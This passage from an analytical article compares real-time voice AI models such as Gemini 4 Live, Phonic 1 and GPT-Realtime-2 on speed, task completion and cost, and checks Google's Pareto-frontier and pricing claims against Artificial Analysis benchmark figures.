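
The high thinking level could also have made the conversation worse, though an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, has nearly the same rating at high thinking (1063) as at minimal (1078). Participants also answer diagnostic questions after each pair of calls, and these might show what put them off. Testing Gemini 4 Live at a lower thinking level, or with an instruction to skip the openers, would help too.

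The arena's tasks are also easier than those in τ-Voice 2.0, so the arena is the better guide for a shop that mostly handles requests to change delivery dates, while τ-Voice 2.0 is better for one that handles returns with missing boxes and split payments.

### The Pareto frontier claim

McNeal reported that Google says Gemini 4 Live is on the Pareto frontier of speed and reasoning quality, meaning that no rival in the comparison should beat it on one measure without being worse on the other. McNeal's article does not name those rivals, but readers can check the claim separately against Artificial Analysis' figures.

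The claim holds for time to first audio and τ-Voice 2.0. In Artificial Analysis' table, only Krafton's Raon SpeechChat starts sooner, at 0.04 seconds, and it has no τ-Voice score. It would need a very high score to displace Gemini, and that seems unlikely because it got only 57.5% on Big Bench Audio.

A place on the frontier doesn't make Gemini 4 Live the best model, because several models can share it. By the estimates above, Phonic 1 and Phonic 1.1 are on it too:

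| Model on the frontier | Time to first audio | τ-Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live | 0.39 s | 79.6% |
| Phonic 1 | 0.61 s | about 85% |
| Phonic 1.1 | 0.80 s | about 87% |

A business that chose Phonic 1 over Gemini 4 Live would wait about a fifth of a second longer for each reply and might complete five or six more calls in every hundred. Gemini 4 Live beats Grok Voice 3.0 and Eleven Realtime v1 Max on both speed and completion rate.

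Google's claim holds for the time to the first sound a caller hears, but the openers leave it unproven for the time to the first useful word. Gemini 4 Live starts speaking only 0.22 seconds before Phonic 1, and a single word takes 0.4 seconds at 150 words a minute. So if Gemini 4 Live uses an opener and Phonic 1 goes straight to its answer, Gemini 4 Live would be slower to the first useful word as well as less accurate, which would put it off the frontier. Phonic's models may also use openers, but there appear to be no figures for how often.

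The two measures also come from different tests. Artificial Analysis measures time to first audio on the Big Bench Audio questions, which don't involve tools, while τ-Voice 2.0 depends on tool use. A model that answers a logic puzzle in 0.39 seconds may take longer to reply when it has to look up an order.

### Prices on like terms

AI Founders reported that Gemini 4 Live costs a third as much as OpenAI's model. That is about right for list prices if the comparison is with GPT-Realtime-2, an older OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-Realtime-2 at $1.15 per hour of incoming audio and $4.61 per hour of generated speech. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, whose prices probably still apply to 4 Live, costs $0.35 and $1.38, or 30% as much.

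Artificial Analysis compares what voice models actually cost to use, since list prices don't show how many tokens each model uses. It runs the same 40 Big Bench Audio questions on each model and divides the bill by the length of the recorded questions. The result covers all the vendor's charges, including those for spoken answers, so it is much higher than the price of incoming audio alone.

By this measure, Google's cost advantage over OpenAI depends on which OpenAI model it is compared with. Gemini 4 Live cost $4.15 per hour of questions, almost the same as GPT-Realtime-2 at high thinking ($4.14). It was 7% cheaper than GPT-Live-1 with Sol ($4.47) and 29% cheaper than GPT-Live-1 with Astra ($5.83). Gemini came close to "a third" of the cost only against GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high thinking ($10.75), where it was 61% cheaper.

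Costs differ even more among Google's own models. Gemini 4 Live cost almost five times as much as 3.8 Live ($0.84), although TestingCatalog reported that the two have the same prices. If that is right, 4 Live must have used far more tokens to answer the same questions. Extra thinking is the most likely cause, and longer spoken answers may have contributed. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, however, switching from minimal to high thinking raised the cost only from $1.50 to $1.75.

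ElevenLabs' and SpaceXAI's models cost $4.80 per hour of questions, which makes Gemini 4 Live about 14% cheaper. But those vendors may bill differently, at a flat rate of eight cents a minute. That would explain why Eleven Realtime v1 Max costs the same as the smaller v1 Mini, and Grok Voice 3.0 the same as its predecessor. Phonic's two models both work out at seven cents a minute.

Under a flat rate, a long spoken answer costs the vendor more but not the customer, so a test with short questions and a lot of reasoning makes Google look expensive. Ordinary calls could reverse that. If ElevenLabs charges eight cents for every minute of a call, the shop's 10,000 six-minute calls would cost

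10,000 × 6 × $0.08 = $4,800.

Gemini 4 Live would cost $1,380 at AI Founders' price of $0.023 a minute. If Google charged again for the conversation history at every turn and each reply used 500 thinking tokens billed at the audio price, the bill could reach about $2,800, still well below $4,800. Google would lose this price advantage only if the model used several times as many thinking tokens.

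Gemini 3.8 Live is the cheapest good option in the table for simple calls. It costs a fifth as much as Gemini 4 Live in Artificial Analysis' test, callers prefer it, and it completes at least as many of the arena's tasks. The shop could use it for delivery questions and send only the complicated returns to Gemini 4 Live, if its software can distinguish the two early in a call.
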